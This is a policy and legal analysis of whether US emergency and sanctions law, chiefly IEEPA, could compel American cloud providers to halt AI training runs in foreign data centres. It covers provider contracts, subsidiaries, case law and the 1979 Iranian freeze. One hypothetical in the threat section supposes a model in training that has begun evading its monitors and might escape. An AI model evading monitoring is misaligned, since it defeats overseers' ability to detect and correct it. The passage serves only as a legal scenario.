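# Emergency Orders Compelling US Cloud Providers to Suspend Customer Workloads Abroad

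## What a suspension order would ask of a cloud provider, and which laws could support it

A suspension order is a government command to a cloud provider to stop a customer's workload, meaning any job the customer runs on rented machines. The US government might, for example, order Amazon, Microsoft or Google to stop a job running in Ireland or Japan. It is not known to have ordered any American provider to stop a job in another country. Researchers are still interested in the idea because AI developers rent so much of their computing power. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies that run data centres as possible "jurisdictional hooks", meaning legal grounds on which a government can claim authority over activity outside its borders.

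Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, cloud companies that run very large data centres in many countries. They group their data centres into regions, and customers choose which region runs their work. A census of the world's cloud providers, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found 225 regions. 132 of those regions, spread across 33 countries, had AI accelerators, the specialised chips that AI systems need. Only 24 of those countries had the equipment to train AI models as well as run them.

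Training is the workload that matters most here. A training run is the computation, on thousands of chips at once, that produces an AI model. It can last for months, and chips fail along the way, so the customer's software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which it can restart. If the provider only switches the machines off, the customer loses the work done since the last checkpoint and can resume wherever it finds enough chips. To keep the run stopped, a government would have to order the provider to identify the right job, halt it, refuse to restart it for the same customer in another region, and probably withhold the checkpoints too.

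### The companies behind a foreign region

A customer using an American provider's data centre in Frankfurt may have a contract with one of the provider's European subsidiaries rather than with the American parent. Under the published customer agreement of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, a German customer contracts with Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, a Luxembourg company. Luxembourg law governs the contract, and the courts of Luxembourg City hear disputes. In a separate list of the firms that process customers' data, AWS names A100 ROW GmbH as the infrastructure provider for the Frankfurt region and Amazon Data Services Ireland Limited for the Irish one. Such a local company may own or lease the site and employ the technicians. The American parent's engineers write much of the software that starts and stops machines across the network.

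According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates by a research group that tracks AI computing, Microsoft gets some of its capacity from smaller cloud firms and rents it to customers. An order to Microsoft might therefore involve chips it does not own, in a building it does not run.

AWS's standard terms give it considerable room to obey a government. It may suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could expose AWS or its affiliates to liability. It may also end the contract at once "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". That clause covers requests as well as legal requirements, and it is not limited to governments with authority over the Luxembourg company. The agreement is stricter about customers' content, which AWS promises not to disclose, or move out of the region they chose, unless the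 law or a binding order requires it. Customers who leave in the ordinary way have thirty days to retrieve their content, which for a training run includes the checkpoints, but a customer whose contract AWS ends at a government's request has no such right.

In another clause, both sides promise to comply with applicable sanctions and export control laws, including those that apply to a US company, and the customer warrants that neither it nor its owners appear on the US government's lists of restricted parties. The Luxembourg company thus accepts by contract some rules that might not bind it by statute. This helps AWS if a customer sues, but it gives the US government no power over the Luxembourg company, since only the parties to the contract can enforce it.

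Customers with accounts in the European Union may still have a claim, because AWS's limits on its liability to them do not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer could argue that cutting it off to comply with a foreign government's order was wilful misconduct. AWS would answer with the termination clause and with another that excuses either side for failures caused by "acts or orders of government". A customer renting thousands of AI chips would probably negotiate its own contract, with the public terms as the provider's opening position.

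### One training run, three possible customers

Suppose a customer has rented 20,000 AI chips in a US hyperscaler's European region and is using them all to train a single model. ORF America's *Behind the Billions*, a study of AI infrastructure spending, puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at more than $5 billion, so at the same rate this one would cost over $1 billion. It would be large for Europe, though much smaller than the biggest clusters in the world. For comparison, the French AI developer Mistral is building a site near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power, according to the industry analyst firm theCUBE Research.

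The legal position depends greatly on who the customer is, even if the building, chips and provider stay the same. The customer might be a US laboratory, since leading American developers work on rented machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The US government can give orders to such a customer at home, without going through its cloud provider, but sanctions law fits this case badly because it depends on a foreign country or national having an interest in the property.

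The customer might instead be a European company with European owners. The foreign interest would then be clear, but the company has probably done nothing that would put it on an American list, and its government would have strong reasons to object to the order.

Or the customer might be a Chinese company's subsidiary that is legally European because it was set up under, for example, Dutch law. US sanctions often take ownership into account as well as place of registration. A company is subject to an asset freeze if persons whose assets are frozen own half or more of it, even if the company is not on a sanctions list. Chinese ownership alone does not trigger that rule. The US government would first have to put the parent on a sanctions list, or write a rule based on the nationality of a customer's owners.

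### Sanctions and export controls

The first law that might support a suspension order is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, which lets a president control dealings in foreign-linked property after declaring a national emergency. Congress passed it to limit powers that presidents had been using in peacetime under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Emergencies under IEEPA are common and last a long time. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service study, counts 69 up to January 2024, with 39 still in force. Early ones targeted foreign states, but later presidents also used the power against individuals and groups, including terrorists, hackers and certain people associated with the International Criminal Court.

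Most IEEPA orders impose sanctions. The president signs an executive order describing the targets, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes the regulations, keeps the list of targets and licenses exceptions. Once OFAC adds a name to the list, a step called designation, Americans may not provide services to the target or deal in its property, whatever their contracts say. The government does not have to serve an order on each company first. The *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR, 2012), for example, require companies to freeze a designated person's property once they have actual or constructive notice, whichever comes first. Constructive notice means the law treats a company as knowing what the government has published.

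OFAC can also act more narrowly by freezing one specific piece of property or restricting it in some lesser way. It can do so through a written order to banks or other "transaction intermediaries", which must then promptly tell the affected customers. Of the ordinary sanctions tools, this one most resembles a suspension order, though it is far from clear that a cloud provider counts as a transaction intermediary.

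The president can assign IEEPA powers to departments other than the Treasury. In a January 2021 letter to Congress, available on the archived White House website, President Trump reported an IEEPA order about foreign hackers who rent American computing. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require providers to verify their customers' identities and keep records. Trump wrote that the United States must also limit certain foreign actors' access to these services.

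Export controls, the second body of law, start from the item supplied rather than from a list of enemies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Some goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States or to move between foreign countries, and the requirement may depend on the destination, the user or the intended use. The president does not need to declare an emergency to use these controls. A president's policy can take effect through an amendment to the EAR, or through an addition to the Entity List of foreign parties to whom exporters may not ship controlled items without a licence. The third and fastest route is an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a stated transaction, with immediate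 effect.

Export controls are difficult to apply to a training run in a European cloud region because the chips have already left the United States, perhaps lawfully, and the customer is only renting time on them. It is unclear whether that rental counts as an export. But export controls apply to American technology even in data centers that no American company runs. Richardson and colleagues found that every foreign AI project whose chips they could identify used US-designed ones.

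### Branches, subsidiaries and the "US person"

Sanctions rules generally impose duties on US persons. In the Iran regulations, the term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, anyone in the United States, and any entity organised under American law, including its foreign branches. TURBOFAC, a commercial guide to OFAC's rules, calls this definition boilerplate that appears in the vast majority of sanctions regulations.

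Branches are mentioned because a branch is legally part of the company that opens it. If a New York bank opens a London office without forming a new company, the office's debts are the bank's debts, and an order to the bank also binds the office. A subsidiary is a separate company whose shares the American parent holds, with its own directors and its own obligations under the law of the place that created it. A100 ROW GmbH is a German company and Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL is a Luxembourg one. Both belong to Amazon, but neither is ordinarily a US person because neither is organised under American law.

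This matters a great deal for the training run in Europe, since hyperscalers hold their foreign regions largely through subsidiaries. But a cloud subsidiary may be less able to use its freedom than, say, a cement manufacturer. Its American employees and its parent are US persons, so the freeze binds them. Under the Iran rules, US persons also may not approve or facilitate a foreign company's transaction that would be unlawful for an American. A German subsidiary that wanted to keep serving a frozen customer would therefore have to manage without the parent's engineers and software, which it probably could not do for long. The freeze also covers property in the "possession or control" of a US person. A parent that can stop a machine in Frankfurt from Seattle arguably controls it, even if the subsidiary owns it. That argument has some force but does not settle the question.

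Two sanctions programmes avoid this problem by expressly covering subsidiaries. The Cuba rules, which rest on the 1917 Act, apply to any "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". OFAC's *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985) extends that phrase to any organisation that Americans own or control, wherever it does business. Before 2012, as TURBOFAC (2012) explains, the basic Iran prohibitions covered Americans' foreign branches but not their subsidiaries. Congress then prohibited foreign companies owned or controlled by a US person from knowingly doing business with Iran that would be illegal for their owner. This applies if the US person holds at least half the equity or a majority of board seats, or controls the company in some other way. The civil penalty for a breach falls on the American parent, which is the company the US government can most easily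 reach.

TURBOFAC's *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556* calls the current Iran programme the only one under IEEPA that extends most of its prohibitions to American-owned foreign companies. But the definitions for the 1979 freeze of Iranian assets, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, also covered organisations anywhere that Americans own or control. That freeze rested on IEEPA decades before Congress passed the 2012 law, so OFAC's usual practice of leaving out foreign subsidiaries looks more like a drafting choice than a limit in the statute. The contrary reading has some support, because Congress evidently thought it worth legislating for Iran, but a president who wanted a suspension order to bind foreign subsidiaries would have a precedent to cite.

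### How much computing American companies run abroad

American providers dominate the cloud business both in the United States and abroad. The World Bank estimates that the country accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. Synergy Research Group's August 2026 industry count, *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking*, puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 57% of all hyperscale data centre capacity, and each has data centres in many countries. About 45% of the world's hyperscale capacity was outside the United States in the third quarter of 2025, based on the US share in Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*. These figures cover all kinds of computing and include Chinese companies' data centres.

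The best direct attempt to measure the American share of AI data centres abroad is by Richardson and colleagues, who collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total value, because they tend to run the expensive ones. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, their share of the value was 56%. Their overall share could well be higher than 48%, because more than a third of the total value had no identifiable operator. Where the operator was known, American companies had about 75% of the value.

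The estimate is rough, as the paper acknowledges. It uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, counts planned projects alongside finished ones, and relies on data collected only up to the third quarter of 2024, which is old for such a fast-changing industry. Chinese projects are probably under-reported. The initial country-by-country search for "sovereign compute projects" may also have favoured projects that governments like to announce.

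Ownership figures are more recent but measure something slightly different. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of that is in the United States, where the government can reach it without a legal theory about foreign branches. Customs records and production data suggest that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and roughly 18% elsewhere, according to an October 2026 update listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

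Combining these numbers is crude, since Epoch AI counts chips and Richardson and colleagues count dollars. But if American companies run 56% of the AI capacity outside the United States, an order to suspend workloads abroad could affect between 10% and 16% of the world's total, depending on whether China's share is included. Richardson and colleagues estimate that Washington might claim authority over 76% of the world's computing power, or up to 80% for AI, but 54 points of that are data centres inside the United States. The smaller figure is still a lot of computing, and a European government whose largest AI clusters sit in American-run cloud regions could be more exposed than the worldwide average suggests.

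A claim of authority is also some way from control. Richardson and colleagues point out that control depends on enforcement power, on the company's cooperation and on agreements between governments, and none of these shows up in a count of data centres. The evidence on them has to come from cases that resemble a suspension order in part, such as freezes on deposits in American banks' foreign branches, or sanctions that cost customers their cloud accounts. Four questions make such cases comparable:

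1. **What power did the government use?** A freeze on property, a licence requirement and a court warrant have different legal tests, and success with one may say little about another.
2. **Who was bound?** The order may have reached only the American parent, or also its branches, its subsidiaries and individual employees.
3. **How fast did compliance come?** A legal duty can begin the moment an order is published, while the actual work of stopping takes hours, weeks or months.
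4. **What resistance did the order meet?** A customer may sue, a foreign court may order the local company to carry on, and a foreign government may make obedience to Washington illegal on its territory.

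## What IEEPA lets a president order after the 2026 tariff ruling

IEEPA's list of presidential powers does not mention cloud computing, so whether it could support a suspension order depends on how broadly courts read its general terms. The Supreme Court examined those terms in a February 2026 case about tariffs.

### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to tax imports. He put a 25% duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. His duties on most Chinese goods reached 145% for a time. Two groups of small businesses sued, one together with 12 states. On 20 February 2026, the justices held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

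Only parts of Chief Justice Roberts's main opinion had a majority. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts on Congress's power to tax and the meaning of the statute's words. The president had relied on a power to "regulate" imports. "Regulate" is one of nine verbs in the clause, alongside investigate, block, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent and prohibit. The majority held that each verb permits a different kind of measure, used either to sanction foreigners or to control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and that none of them lets a president raise revenue.

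This reasoning helps the government's case for a suspension order more than it hurts it. An American provider renting machines to a foreign customer is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce, and the majority gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what the verbs ordinarily do. Kagan, in an opinion joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, made the same point by pairing the nine verbs with 11 kinds of dealing to get 99 possible actions. She found that 98 of them impose penalties, restrictions or controls on foreign commerce, and that only a tariff would raise money. Prohibiting the use of rented chips would be one of the 98.

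But the Court did not rule on any of those other actions. It declined to define the full extent of even the power to regulate imports, so its remarks about the other verbs help the government but are not binding. The ruling also gave the government little hope of claiming powers that IEEPA's text does not grant. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court had let the executive branch suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran without authorisation in IEEPA's text, partly because Congress had long accepted the executive settling such claims. The 2026 majority called that decision "exceedingly narrow".

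### The major questions doctrine

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) that judges who apply the doctrine demand clear authorisation from Congress when the executive claims a power of extraordinary breadth or economic and political significance. They are especially suspicious when officials find the power in an old statute that nobody had used that way. In 2023 the Court used the doctrine to stop the government from cancelling $430 billion of student debt under a law that let the education secretary "waive or modify" loan rules. Those words could have covered cancellation, but the Court required clearer authorisation for a power that large.

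A customer fighting a suspension order would point out that no president is known to have used IEEPA to stop a computing job abroad. That novelty alone would probably not defeat the order. Roberts also stressed that the tariffs were expected by the government to cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, and that they took over Congress's power to tax. One training run on chips worth about $1 billion is tiny by comparison, and presidents have been blocking and prohibiting foreign transactions under IEEPA since the 1970s. An order against every foreign workload on American clouds would be easier to attack because of its scale, since it might affect a tenth or more of the world's AI computing.

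The justices' views on the major questions doctrine are also unfavourable to the customer. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary in the tariff case, and Kagan has long objected to requiring specially clear wording. Justice Kavanaugh, whose dissent Justices Thomas and Alito joined, would not apply it to foreign affairs in the same way. Chief Justice Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, but he left open how he would treat "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". To win on the doctrine, the customer would have to persuade all three justices who used it in 2026 and at least two who did not, so it would do better to argue about IEEPA's individual requirements.

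### Applying the requirements to the three customers

Section 1701 of IEEPA governs when a president may act, and section 1702 governs what the president may then order. The table applies both sections to the imagined training run on 20,000 chips in a European region.

| Requirement | US laboratory | European company | Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat with a foreign source | Doubtful if the danger lies in its own model | Likely, if the president can describe a serious threat | Likely, perhaps under an existing emergency |
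| Property with a foreign interest | Only through the provider's subsidiary or some other foreign party | Yes, through its own contract and data | Yes, through its own contract and data |
| A person or property under US jurisdiction | Yes, through the American provider | Yes, through the American provider | Yes, through the American provider |
| No exemption for informational materials | Probably met for training | Probably met for training | Probably met for training |

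### A threat from abroad

Section 1701, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to America's economy, foreign policy or national security that originates "in whole or substantial part" outside the country. The president must declare a national emergency over that threat and may use IEEPA's powers only to deal with it. Using them against a new threat requires a new declaration.

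The Chinese-owned customer is the easiest case. In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over the danger from foreign-controlled technology companies, and in 2020 he relied on it to act against the video app TikTok. If that emergency is still in force, a president could use it to issue an order about a Chinese-owned AI developer without declaring a new emergency.

Any threat from the European company clearly comes from abroad, but the president would have to say what the threat is. A French or German firm training a large model is not obviously an extraordinary threat to the United States. It is uncertain whether a court would examine this point. In the tariff case, the government argued that judges cannot review a declaration of emergency, and the majority struck down the tariffs without deciding whether trade deficits were an emergency.

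The American laboratory is a much harder case. Suppose its researchers in San Francisco warn the government that the model they are training in Europe has begun to evade its monitors. The people who designed the model and those who discovered the danger are all American. The government could argue that the model is running in Europe, where it might escape or fall into the wrong hands, and that "substantial part" allows for a threat with mixed causes. This argument has some merit, because nothing in section 1701 requires the person behind the threat to be foreign.

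But the danger would be much the same if the chips were in Ohio. On the government's reading, the president's emergency powers over an American company's research would depend on which data centre the company chose, and it would be strange for Congress to draw the line there. The argument is stronger if the warning concerns a foreign government's attempt to steal the model, because the source of the threat is then foreign whoever owns the model. The president could not easily switch between these grounds, since an emergency declared over foreign theft would not justify stopping a run because of the model's own behaviour.

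### What the president may order

Under 50 U.S.C. § 1702, the president may act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", so a suspension order could be a letter to a single provider. The statute's nine verbs, which include "compel" and "prohibit", apply to many dealings in property, including its use, holding, withholding and transfer. These powers fit the parts of a suspension order fairly well. The president could prohibit the customer from using the chips, prohibit a new rental in another region, and compel the provider to withhold the checkpoints. To identify the workload, the president may require anyone to produce records about property in which a foreign national has an interest.

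A provider can usually comply with a ban on serving a customer by switching the machines off. If the government also wanted the provider to save a final checkpoint for investigators and lock every earlier copy, it would need to use IEEPA's power to "direct and compel". In 2001 Congress added a power to block dealings "during the pendency of an investigation", which would let officials stop a workload before deciding whether the customer was dangerous.

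IEEPA lets the president confiscate chips or a model only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only if the property belongs to foreigners who took part or helped. In peacetime the government could keep a customer's checkpoint locked for years, but the customer would still own it.

### Whether computing time is property

The main clause of section 1702 covers only dealings in property, and a cloud customer does not own the chips it uses. The most useful case on this point is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a November 2024 decision by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

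In 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes different people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. Parts of the service were immutable smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that nobody can alter or remove. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) quotes the court's account that more than a thousand volunteers took part in a procedure that permanently removed everyone's ability to update or control the code. The court ruled that the programs were not property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. NYU's *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions* quotes the court's observation that the North Koreans OFAC was targeting could still retrieve their assets after the sanctions.

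Rented computing differs from Tornado Cash on each of these points. The provider or one of its subsidiaries owns or leases the machines, the customer has a contractual right to use them, and the provider can shut the customer out. The law firm BCLP argues in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that the ruling would not apply to services whose operators keep some control or can exclude users.

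The Fifth Circuit also considered OFAC's definition of property, which includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes the court as accepting that people may own rights in both. A reservation of 20,000 chips fits that description quite well. But OFAC's definition would not settle the matter by itself. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* reports that the court refused to give it special deference, following *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

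A customer could still argue that computing time is a service it consumes as the provider delivers it, so there is no property to freeze. This seems weak, because the chips, the contract and the stored checkpoints are all owned by someone. *Van Loon* could become a real obstacle after the training run if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to work. Once thousands of people have copied the file, nobody can exclude others from using it, and the government would have roughly the problem it had with Tornado Cash.

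### Who supplies the foreign interest

A foreign country or one of its nationals must also have "any interest" in the property. The European company meets this requirement through its contract and its data. So does the Dutch subsidiary, because it is a foreign company regardless of who owns it. Its Chinese parent helps the president show a threat but is not needed to meet this requirement.

An American laboratory has no foreign interest of its own, so the government would have to find one elsewhere. In Frankfurt, for example, AWS uses a German subsidiary as its infrastructure provider, and a German landlord might own the building. The statute requires only "any" interest and sets no minimum, so a German company's ownership of the servers would literally be a foreign interest in property the laboratory is using. The president may also define IEEPA's terms by regulation, and could define them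 to cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

The government has a respectable argument based on the German subsidiary, though it appears to be untested. The laboratory would reply that the subsidiary is wholly owned by an American parent, so it is foreign only on paper, and that it has no stake in the model. The landlord gives the government a weaker argument, because owning a building does not give anyone an interest in the chips inside it. More broadly, if a foreign landlord or subsidiary were always enough, almost any American business with premises abroad would come within IEEPA, and the foreign-interest requirement would hardly restrict the president. Judges who read "regulate" in context in 2026 might well read "any interest" the same way and require some connection between the foreigner's interest and the declared threat.

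A president might avoid the problem by giving the laboratory an order under a different law, as the Commerce Department did with its June 2026 export control letter to Anthropic.

The jurisdiction requirement is easier to meet for all three customers. IEEPA covers dealings by any person, or with respect to any property, subject to US jurisdiction. Either is enough, so the chips can be in Frankfurt as long as someone under US jurisdiction is dealing with them, and the American parent company plainly is. Whether Washington can also bind the parent's foreign offices and subsidiaries directly is a separate question, which courts faced in cases over the bank freezes and pipeline embargo of 1979 to 1986.

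### The exemption for informational materials

A president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The statute's open-ended list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. The exemption is known as the Berman Amendment (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Marland v. Trump*, 2021). Congress added it in 1988, after officials seized magazines arriving from embargoed countries, and in 1994 extended it to newer media "regardless of format or medium of transmission".

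Two federal judges applied the exemption to an online service in 2020. President Trump had told the Secretary of Commerce to list prohibited dealings with TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. The list, set out in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), banned app stores from distributing TikTok after 27 September and banned companies from providing internet hosting and several other network services to it after 12 November. The hosting ban resembled a suspension order because it required companies to stop running one customer's software, but its aim was to end TikTok's operation inside the United States.

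Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app store ban on 27 September, the day it was due to begin. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the whole list in *Marland v. Trump*, a case brought by TikTok users. On 7 December Nichols also blocked the rest of the list. Both judges found the bans probably fell within the exemption.

The government argued in *Marland* that it was only regulating dealings between businesses. ASIL Insights (2021), published by the American Society of International Law, quotes Beetlestone's reply that the effect would be to prevent users from exchanging data on the app. She thought Congress had included the word "indirectly" to cover exactly this kind of effect. The bans would have stopped 100 million Americans from sharing videos with each other and with more than 600 million users abroad. She accepted that a measure with only a tangential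 effect on information would be different. Techdirt's *Judge Rejected Ban On TikTok* (2020) quotes Nichols's September opinion, in which he found the exemption especially apt for a medium that "exists primarily to share protected informational materials".

These were preliminary injunctions, so the judges were predicting who would probably win, not giving final judgment. Even if their reasoning is fully accepted, it does little to protect a training run, because a cluster of 20,000 chips is there to do calculations and a model still in training is not exchanging anything with the public. A provider that hosted a finished chatbot for millions of users would be much closer to TikTok's position. An order to halt training is therefore legally safer for the government than an order to switch off a model already in use.

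A developer might do better to argue that the weights themselves are informational material. Weights are a file of numbers, and Congress made the exemption for informational materials apply regardless of format. Developers often publish weights for anyone to download, much as an author publishes a text. An order requiring the provider to withhold the checkpoints would stop the customer from moving that file across a border, which looks more like a ban on exporting information than an order to switch off a machine does.

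There are good arguments against treating model weights as informational materials exempt from IEEPA. All the statute's examples are things that people read, watch or listen to, whereas weights are a working part of a machine and mean nothing to a reader. OFAC's Iran regulations also deny the exemption to material that does not fully exist at the time of the transaction, which would exclude a model halfway through training. A court might doubt that restriction now that it owes the agency less deference. Finished and published weights have a plausible claim to the exemption, a half-trained checkpoint has a weak one, and rented computing has almost none unless its main purpose is to carry information between people.

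The exemption does not protect exports subject to certain older export controls or acts that violate the Espionage Act, and the government could use either exception against a claim about weights. Congress repealed the export control provisions in 2018 but left IEEPA's references to them in place, so it is unclear whether an item that BIS controls today would lose its protection. The administration invoked the Espionage Act against TikTok, but Nichols found it "not plausible" that the law covered users' films and photographs, as Axios reported in *Unsealed opinion* (2020). The Act might cover the weights of a model built for the American military, but it is unlikely to cover a European company's commercial model.

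### How a current emergency order is built

President Trump used IEEPA for another technology order six months after losing the tariff case. On 26 August he signed *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), which declared an emergency over foreign-made equipment in the American electricity grid. He found that such equipment might contain hidden means of remote access, and that relying on foreign suppliers left the country open to disruption. He also said the growth of data centres and AI meant that a successful attack on the grid would do more damage than before. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the order significantly expands one from 2020, which led the Energy Department to issue a prohibition.

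The order's central clause follows IEEPA's wording closely. It prohibits buying, importing, transferring or installing foreign-produced grid equipment if the transaction involves both property with a foreign interest and a person or property under US jurisdiction. That interest may come through "an interest in a contract for the provision of the equipment", which shows that the White House still reads "any interest" broadly. Similar wording would easily cover a foreign customer's cloud contract.

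The prohibition applies to a foreign transformer only if the Secretary of Energy first determines that the equipment or a related service comes from someone linked to a "Covered Foreign Entity", and that the transaction poses a serious risk. Covered entities include any country under a US arms embargo, along with people and companies it owns or controls. The secretary may add others whose conduct harms American national security or foreign policy. The secretary has 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to issue any necessary rules. An order about cloud workloads could have the same structure, with the Secretary of Commerce deciding which customers are covered.

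A second power applies to equipment that is already installed. Once the secretary has made the necessary findings, the secretary may order it isolated, disconnected, replaced or removed. The secretary must first consider the effect on reliability and safety, whether secure replacements exist, and whether essential services can continue. The work may be phased in. This power resembles stopping a job that is already running, and it may go further than IEEPA allows. The equipment may now belong entirely to an American utility, yet the clause does not repeat the requirement of a foreign interest. The administration could perhaps point to continuing software or maintenance contracts with the foreign manufacturer as the foreign interest. If courts accepted that argument, the case for an order against an American laboratory using foreign-owned servers would also look stronger.

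The order also applies "notwithstanding any contract" and lets the secretary direct "the timing and manner of the cessation" of prohibited transactions. A government that wanted to suspend training runs could copy both provisions but would have to leave out the slower ones, because a training run might well finish while officials were still writing rules.

The grid order is a weaker precedent for acting abroad. It protects machinery inside the United States from foreign suppliers, whereas a suspension order would reach a customer's workloads in a foreign country. IEEPA's wording allows both, but the foreign government involved would have far more reason to object to a suspension order.

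### Challenges in court

IEEPA creates no special procedure for challenging an order, so a customer or provider would sue in the ordinary federal courts. Either could argue that the president or a department had exceeded the powers Congress granted, and an American laboratory could add constitutional claims about free speech and due process. In *Marland*, the Justice Department argued that courts cannot review emergency actions based on national security, but the judge rejected this, as Goldman describes in *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*. The government does have a considerable advantage because it may show classified evidence to the judge in private, and the customer might never learn why the government considered its workload dangerous.

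Courts can move quickly. TikTok won its first injunction nine days after suing on 18 September 2020, but the Commerce Department had announced the bans in advance, which left time for a hearing before they took effect. A suspension order with immediate effect would leave no time for one. If judges let a measure continue during an appeal, the wait can be much longer. Trump announced the first IEEPA tariffs on 1 February 2025, and they stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled more than a year later, because the lower courts had paused their own decisions against them. A favourable judgment would be of little use to an AI developer that had already lost its chips for a year.

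Providers have less reason than customers to fight an IEEPA order. Section 1702 releases anyone who complies from the obligations that the order overrides, and provides that nobody is liable "in any court" for what they do in good faith to carry it out. An American court would apply that protection if a customer sued a provider for breach of contract, but a court in Luxembourg, where AWS's agreement places disputes with its German customers, would not have to.

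### Penalties

A provider that ignored the order would face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (the statutory figure, before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the customer pays $2 an hour for each of its 20,000 chips, the rent is $960,000 a day, so each extra day of service could add $1.92 million to the maximum penalty, and a month could add about $58 million. A hyperscaler could afford that, but its executives and engineers would probably worry more about the criminal provisions, which apply to any person who wilfully breaks an order or attempts or conspires to do so.

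### How Congress can end an emergency

The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using IEEPA, report to it immediately afterward, and report again at least every six months. None of these steps requires Congress's consent. Emergencies also lapse unless the president renews them each year, but Casey and colleagues report that some experts regard renewal as a formality.

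The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the House and Senate end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. After the Supreme Court held in another case that Congress could not overturn executive action this way, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers. According to Casey and colleagues, Congress did not attempt to terminate an IEEPA emergency until 2023, and such emergencies often last nearly a decade. The one President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran was still in force when the Supreme Court decided the tariff case.

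## Bank freezes and a pipeline embargo: orders to American firms' foreign offices, 1979 to 1986

Presidents Carter and Reagan both tried to control what American companies' foreign offices did. Carter froze Iran's assets in 1979 and Reagan froze Libya's in 1986, both under IEEPA. The freezes covered money in American banks' London branches. In 1982 Reagan used export law to bar American companies' European subsidiaries from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The banks obeyed at once, but the best-known of the subsidiaries shipped its equipment anyway, while French police supervised the loading.

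### The Iranian freeze of November 1979

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. On 14 November Iran's acting foreign minister, Abol-Hassan Bani-Sadr, announced that the country would withdraw its reserves from American banks. Treasury Secretary William Miller telephoned Carter with the news at 5:45 a.m. Washington time. According to Time's *Iran*, Carter had a freeze order ready and signed it at about 8 a.m. The Code of Federal Regulations' *31 C.F.R. Subpart B* sets the freeze's legal start at 8:10 a.m., less than two and a half hours after Miller's call.

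The government could move this fast because Carter had already asked the leading banks to watch for movements in Iranian accounts, and that morning his aides had telephoned bankers and several foreign governments to warn them. *Why did Chase move so fast?*, an article by Field and Adam published soon afterwards in the magazine Euromoney, reported that some bankers outside the United States suspected at least one big American bank of freezing Iranian money before Carter gave the order.

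This was the first emergency declared under IEEPA. The White House admitted the same day that it did not know how much money was at stake. Miller told reporters that the freeze was a response to the threatened withdrawal and had nothing to do with the embassy. European bankers wondered how a withdrawal of unknown size could be an extraordinary threat to the American economy. An Iranian source told Field and Adam that Iran could have withdrawn only about $1 billion immediately, because most of its deposits were fixed-term.

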